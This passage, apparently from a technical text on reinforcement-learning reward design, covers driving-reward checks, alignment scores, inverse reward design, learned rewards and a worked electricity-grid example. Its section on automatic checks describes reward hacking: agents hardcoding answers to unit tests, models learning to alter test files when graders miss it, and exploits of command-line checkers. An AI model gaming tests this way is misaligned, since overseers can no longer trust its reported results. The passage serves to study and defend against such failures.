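Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues studied 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They retrained standard agents on every reward the participants had tried. For 15 participants (68%), a rejected reward did much better than the final choice with at least one of three algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that gave an agent about 138,000 steps without hunger over its training and chose one that gave the same kind of agent about 1,000.

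The 68% probably includes some choices that were simply bad, because the test didn't check whether the final reward was better with the participant's own algorithm. Booth and colleagues avoided this problem in a larger experiment. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' results, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A designer who tunes a reward with one discount factor therefore learns very little about how that reward will perform with another.

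### Eight checks

A designer can find many faults in a reward function without training an agent. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) proposes eight checks and applies them to rewards from 19 published papers on self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers to fill in missing details.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result for the driving papers |
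|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for how the agent behaves, without a guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 clearly had shaping rewards |
| Preference order | Two episodes that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The chance of disaster that the reward accepts | All 9 accepted far too many crashes |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that earns more than good behaviour | No catastrophic cases |
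| Missing outcomes | Results that people care about and the reward ignores | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms that count the same result | No count |
| Trial and error | Weights that the designer tuned until an agent did well | All 8 research teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | A missing discount factor, step length or rule for ending episodes | 9 of 10 papers |

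Failing one of the first five checks means that the reward has a fault. The other three are warnings.

A shaping reward that looks harmless can make driving less safe. One paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping rewards separated them from the task reward or discussed whether they changed the optimal policy.

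A reward for the right outcome can still measure it badly. Suppose a taxi's reward is the share of the route it completes. A service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

They suspect that trial and error had already removed the blatant loopholes from the published rewards. They accept trial and error for tuning a shaping reward that the designer keeps separate, and when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what counts as a good outcome, but they object to changing the definition of the task so that a particular algorithm scores well.

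### The crash rate that a reward accepts

The check on preference order needs only two episodes. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts only a few points for a crash. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes halfway earns about 501 points and the parked car earns 0.

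A reward can rank these two episodes correctly and still tolerate a great many crashes. Knox and colleagues show this with a published reward for crossing a road junction. The car loses 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side:

| Episode | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses in 4 seconds | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Stays parked until the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
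| Crashes halfway across | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

Now suppose a policy crosses safely with probability p and otherwise crashes. It scores the same as staying parked when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving over staying parked even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. The route is about 20 metres long, so this is one collision for every 110 metres or so of driving.

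Under the strictest of the nine rewards, about one collision per kilometre was acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than that.

The designer can use the same equation to set the collision penalty. For crossing to score higher than staying parked only when the crash risk is below one in a million, the junction reward would have to subtract about 1.8 million points for a collision. The acceptable risk also depends on the time limit. If the limit were 60 seconds, the parked car would lose 3 points, and crossing would score higher even with a crash risk of up to about one in three.

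An untrained agent crashes often, so a realistic crash penalty could teach it never to drive. Knox and colleagues say the designer can avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full size during training. They suggest setting the reward weights by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020.

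### Scoring agreement with people

Comparing two episodes gives a yes or no. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (a trajectory is the record of one episode). A person ranks a set of episodes, and the program ranks them again by their returns. Without ties, the score is

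(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. Nobody has to know the intended reward, and potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged in tasks that never end, provided that all the episodes start in the same way.

Their example is another driving task. A successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth item is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, which averages 4. The reward ranks this gamble above the parked car, but a person would probably prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

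The researchers tested the score with 11 practitioners on the task with food and water. Participants saw an "expert" ranking of 12 episodes, then chose between pairs of rewards. They picked the better reward 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. The ranking came from the task's performance measure, so it was cleaner than one from a real expert would be.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, made the test harder. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Six of them saw the score, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small and the results varied widely within each, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Setting the weights was still slow, as people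 changed them 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

A reward can score highly and still have a serious fault, because every pair counts equally. With 20 episodes there are 190 pairs. If the reward reverses only the best two episodes, the score is 188/190, or about 0.99, yet an agent that can produce either episode will choose the wrong one. The score also doesn't measure how the reward treats behaviour outside the ranked episodes, so the researchers recommend collecting episodes from agents trained on different rewards.

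### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* starts from the idea that a designer's reward is a clue to what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that the designer chose a reward that works well in the environments they had in mind. Let V be the intended return that an agent earns in the training environment when it follows the written reward. The probability that a designer writes that reward is then proportional to

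exp(β × V)

where β says how good the designer is at writing rewards. From this, the program works backwards to a probability for each possible intended reward. Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in training come out about equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote.

Suppose a designer penalises only transmission losses and trains the electricity agent in a simulator where it must ship 100 MWh and can choose only the route. The agent splits the shipment over two lines, as the designer hoped. The town always has enough power in this simulator, so adding a penalty of 1 or 100 points per MWh of unmet demand would not have changed the agent's behaviour.

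Later the agent can also choose how much to ship. Shipping nothing scores 0, −95 or −9,500, depending on which penalty the designer would have wanted. Supplying the town over both lines scores −2.5 in each case. An agent that chooses the plan with the best worst case therefore supplies the town, even though the written reward has no term for supply.

This result depends on which outcome scores zero. Suppose the program instead counts the MWh delivered, and some of the candidate rewards treat deliveries as bad. Delivering nothing then scores 0 under every candidate reward, while supplying the town scores below 0 under some of them, so the cautious agent cuts off the town's power. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by measuring outcomes relative to what the agent had experienced in training.

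"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small maps where a robot looks for a target on dirt and grass. The designer's training map had no lava, but about 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

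The method typically fails by being too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They propose that the robot ask the designer instead. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reduces the designer's work by letting them write a separate reward for each environment and treating all of these rewards as evidence about one intended reward.

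A second weakness is the assumption that the written reward works in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that this assumption fails in their simulations, where the written reward leads to very poor behaviour from the start. They keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it. They train an agent, show a person its episodes beside those of an acceptable reference policy, and ask which are better.

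When the written reward ranks two episodes incorrectly, the program could raise the score of the better episode or lower the score of the worse one. It is designed to favour lowering the worse one's score, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that overvalue something. For the boat that circled in a lagoon, this would mean reducing the points for the targets. When the written reward ranks the episodes correctly, the program is designed to leave their scores unchanged.

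The repaired rewards matched or beat rewards learned from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons. But a program that knew the intended reward made the comparisons, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human judgements.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Many systems learn the whole reward from people's choices between pairs of episodes. The usual method assumes that a person prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with probability

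1 / (1 + exp(G₂ − G₁))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns under the reward that the program is learning. Equal returns give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The program adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the person's answers as well as possible.

One confident mistake can distort the fit. If the learned reward strongly favours an episode that the person rejected, the usual method keeps pulling hard to correct it, even when the person simply clicked the wrong button. Muslimani and colleagues use a formula in the 2026 paper whose pull fades as the disagreement grows. They compared both methods with the rewards that came with three simulated tasks:

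| Task and measure | New formula | Usual formula | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Hopper, final score | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Reacher, final score | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |

The differences between the two formulas could be due to chance. The gap between the learned rewards and the tasks' own rewards is much larger. In Hopper and Reacher, the comparison favours the tasks' own rewards because the final score is the return under those rewards. Lunar Lander uses a different final score, and the learned rewards still fell short there.

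In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, a learned reward did better than the existing one. The program used 1,429 comparisons, in which the faster lap always won, to learn how many points to give for progress along the track. Labels based on lap times are far more consistent than a person's. The existing reward gave 1 point and led to an average lap time of 276 seconds. The usual formula for learning from comparisons settled on 0.5 points and led to 278 seconds, while a new formula settled on 7 points and led to 271 seconds.

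A learned reward typically fails when an agent optimises it too strongly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the intended return has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. The return may rise or fall throughout, but if it rises and then falls, the best place to stop is the turning point, which the paper calls the hacking threshold. Finding this threshold requires some measure of the intended return.

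Another approach is to trust the reward less where it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when value estimates differ or annotators disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but with simulated annotators. The method also assumes that errors produce disagreement, so it offers little protection against an error shared by all the estimates and annotators.

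### Rewards written by language models

A designer can also describe the task to a language model and ask it to write the reward function as code. These methods usually train an agent with that reward, show the model the results and let it revise the code. This automates trial and error, so it needs a simulator or a real system in which failures do no harm.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests how good the code is before any such revision. It uses Google's Gemini 3 and simulations of insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and motorway traffic. Each simulation has two intended rewards, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the code agrees with them.

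For an insulin reward that prioritised the patient's health, the model's code scored 0.16 when the model was given only the task and the available measurements. A realistic description of the goals raised the score to 0.27. A very detailed description, which another model wrote after reading the intended reward's code, raised it only to 0.21. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so better descriptions had no clear effect.

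Their own method, published in September 2026, has a language model answer questions about outcomes instead of choosing the weights. First, two copies of the model hold a conversation, one playing a person affected by the decision and the other a facilitator. They agree on a short list of measurable outcomes, write code for each and guess its likely range. A program then makes up pairs of episodes by drawing random values from these ranges, without running the simulator, and the model chooses the better episode in each pair.

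The electricity reward shows how the answers determine a weight. Suppose the reward is minus the energy lost, minus w times the unmet demand. The program offers a choice between losing 20 MWh while meeting all demand and losing nothing while falling 10 MWh short. Choosing the first implies that w is above 2. The next question might set 100 MWh of losses against the same shortfall, which tests whether w is above 10. The program picks the question whose answer varies most across the weights that are still possible, and it changes at most two outcomes at a time to keep the question easy.

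With the same written descriptions, the two approaches gave these scores for insulin dosing:

| Intended reward and description | Model writes the reward code | Model compares made-up episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Health first, realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Health first, very detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Treatment costs and risk of death, realistic | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Treatment costs and risk of death, very detailed | 0.84 | 0.95 |

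The model seems better at comparing outcomes than at setting weights, though the two methods also use different lists of outcomes. For one of the traffic rewards, however, the comparison method did worse than direct code with the realistic description and reached only 0.20 with the very detailed one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried the September method with answers from a program that knew the intended reward. With those answers, the method did about as well as methods that learn from real episodes. But the program had to translate the intended reward into the new list of outcomes, and the researchers fitted that translation to the same 500 episodes they later used for scoring. The results with a language model's answers are therefore a fairer test.

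No human has answered the questions yet. Some of the made-up episodes may be physically impossible, and a doctor may not be able to say which of two impossible patients is doing better. If the initial conversation leaves out an outcome, later questions cannot add it.

### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check the result. A coding agent can earn 1 point if its code passes a set of unit tests and 0 otherwise. Like the reward for winning at chess, this reward is quick to compute and doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

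But the tests cover only a few cases. If three tests check whether a program sorts a list, a program that stores the three correct answers passes them all. The designer can keep some tests hidden, so that the agent can't prepare for them, and prevent the agent from changing the test files. The experiments with altered unit tests showed that a model learns to make such changes when the grader doesn't detect them.

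Checkers for other computer tasks have similar gaps. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses a set of command-line tasks whose checkers rewarded thousands of exploits, though the prompts had asked the models to look for them. The paper's small detector caught 83% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. Without the models' written reasoning, it caught only 9%, so a designer can't rely on it if an agent doesn't write down its reasoning.

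### Testing the electricity reward

The checks on preference order, risk and trained behaviour can be combined into one procedure. Suppose the electricity agent runs the town's supply for a week of 2,016 steps. It decides how much electricity to ship and over which lines. The town needs 95 MWh per step. A bad connection causes a blackout, which ends the episode, but shipping nothing lets the episode continue.

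The designer first lists some possible weeks and ranks them from best to worst without looking at any reward. The list should include a week under the null policy and at least one that ends early. The designer then computes the return of each week under three candidate rewards. The first subtracts 1 point per MWh lost as heat. The second also subtracts 2 points per MWh of unmet demand, but counts only one step of unmet demand after a blackout. The third counts the unmet demand for all remaining steps and subtracts those points at the moment of the blackout.

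| Week, from best to worst | Losses only | Losses and unmet demand | Same, counting the rest of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supply over two lines | −5,040 | −5,040 | −5,040 |
| Full supply over one line | −10,080 | −10,080 | −10,080 |
| Two lines, then a blackout at midweek | −2,520 | −2,710 | −194,040 |
| Two lines, then a blackout after one step | −2.5 | −192.5 | −382,852.5 |
| Nothing shipped all week | 0 | −383,040 | −383,040 |
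| Agreement with the ranking | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The reward for losses alone ranks the policies almost in reverse. The reward that counts one step after a blackout correctly ranks the null policy last, but it ranks an immediate blackout first. If the designer had left both blackouts off the list, this reward would have scored a perfect 1.

Next comes the check on risk. Suppose that using both lines carries a probability q of an immediate blackout, while using one line is safe. Under the reward that counts the rest of the week, the two plans are equal when

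5,040 + 377,812.5q = 10,080

so q is about 1.3%. The agent would accept a week-long blackout about once every 75 weeks to save 2.5 MWh per step. If the designer would accept a chance of only one in 10,000, the penalty for unmet demand has to rise from 2 points per MWh to about 263. At that point the designer may prefer to make supply a constraint.

The designer also has to repeat the calculation with the discount factor that the agent will use. Under the third reward with γ = 0.99, a week of full supply over one line returns about −500. A week on two lines with a midweek blackout returns about −258, of which −250 is for losses and −8 for the blackout. The blackout loses the agent 191,520 points, but it happens a thousand steps after the start, when discounting reduces each point to 0.00004 of its value. The agent will still prevent a blackout if it can do so as the blackout approaches, but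 it will accept a choice on Monday that makes a blackout on Thursday unavoidable. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the week without a blackout again has the higher return.

The designer trains an agent only after these steps, and preferably trains several, with different algorithms and settings. The designer records the energy delivered, the losses and the hours of blackout separately from the return, and watches the episodes that score highest. If an agent does something unwanted, the designer adds that week to the list, ranks it and computes all the returns again. The list then includes every known failure, so a later change to the weights can't bring one back unnoticed.

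The procedure would miss a failure that nobody lists and no trained agent finds, such as disconnecting every home. If the program calculates unmet demand only for connected homes, a week with every home disconnected scores 0, and no week in the table scores higher. The third reward still matches the designer's ranking perfectly, because the ranking doesn't include such a week.

A mistake in the ranking would also go unnoticed. If using both lines wears them out within two years, an engineer who judges single weeks will still rank the plan that uses both first, and the reward will also score it highest. The returns in the table assume accurate meters, so they don't cover an agent that can alter a reading. Even if the reward is right, an agent trained only in mild weather may learn to ship 100 MWh every time and leave the town short on the first cold day.
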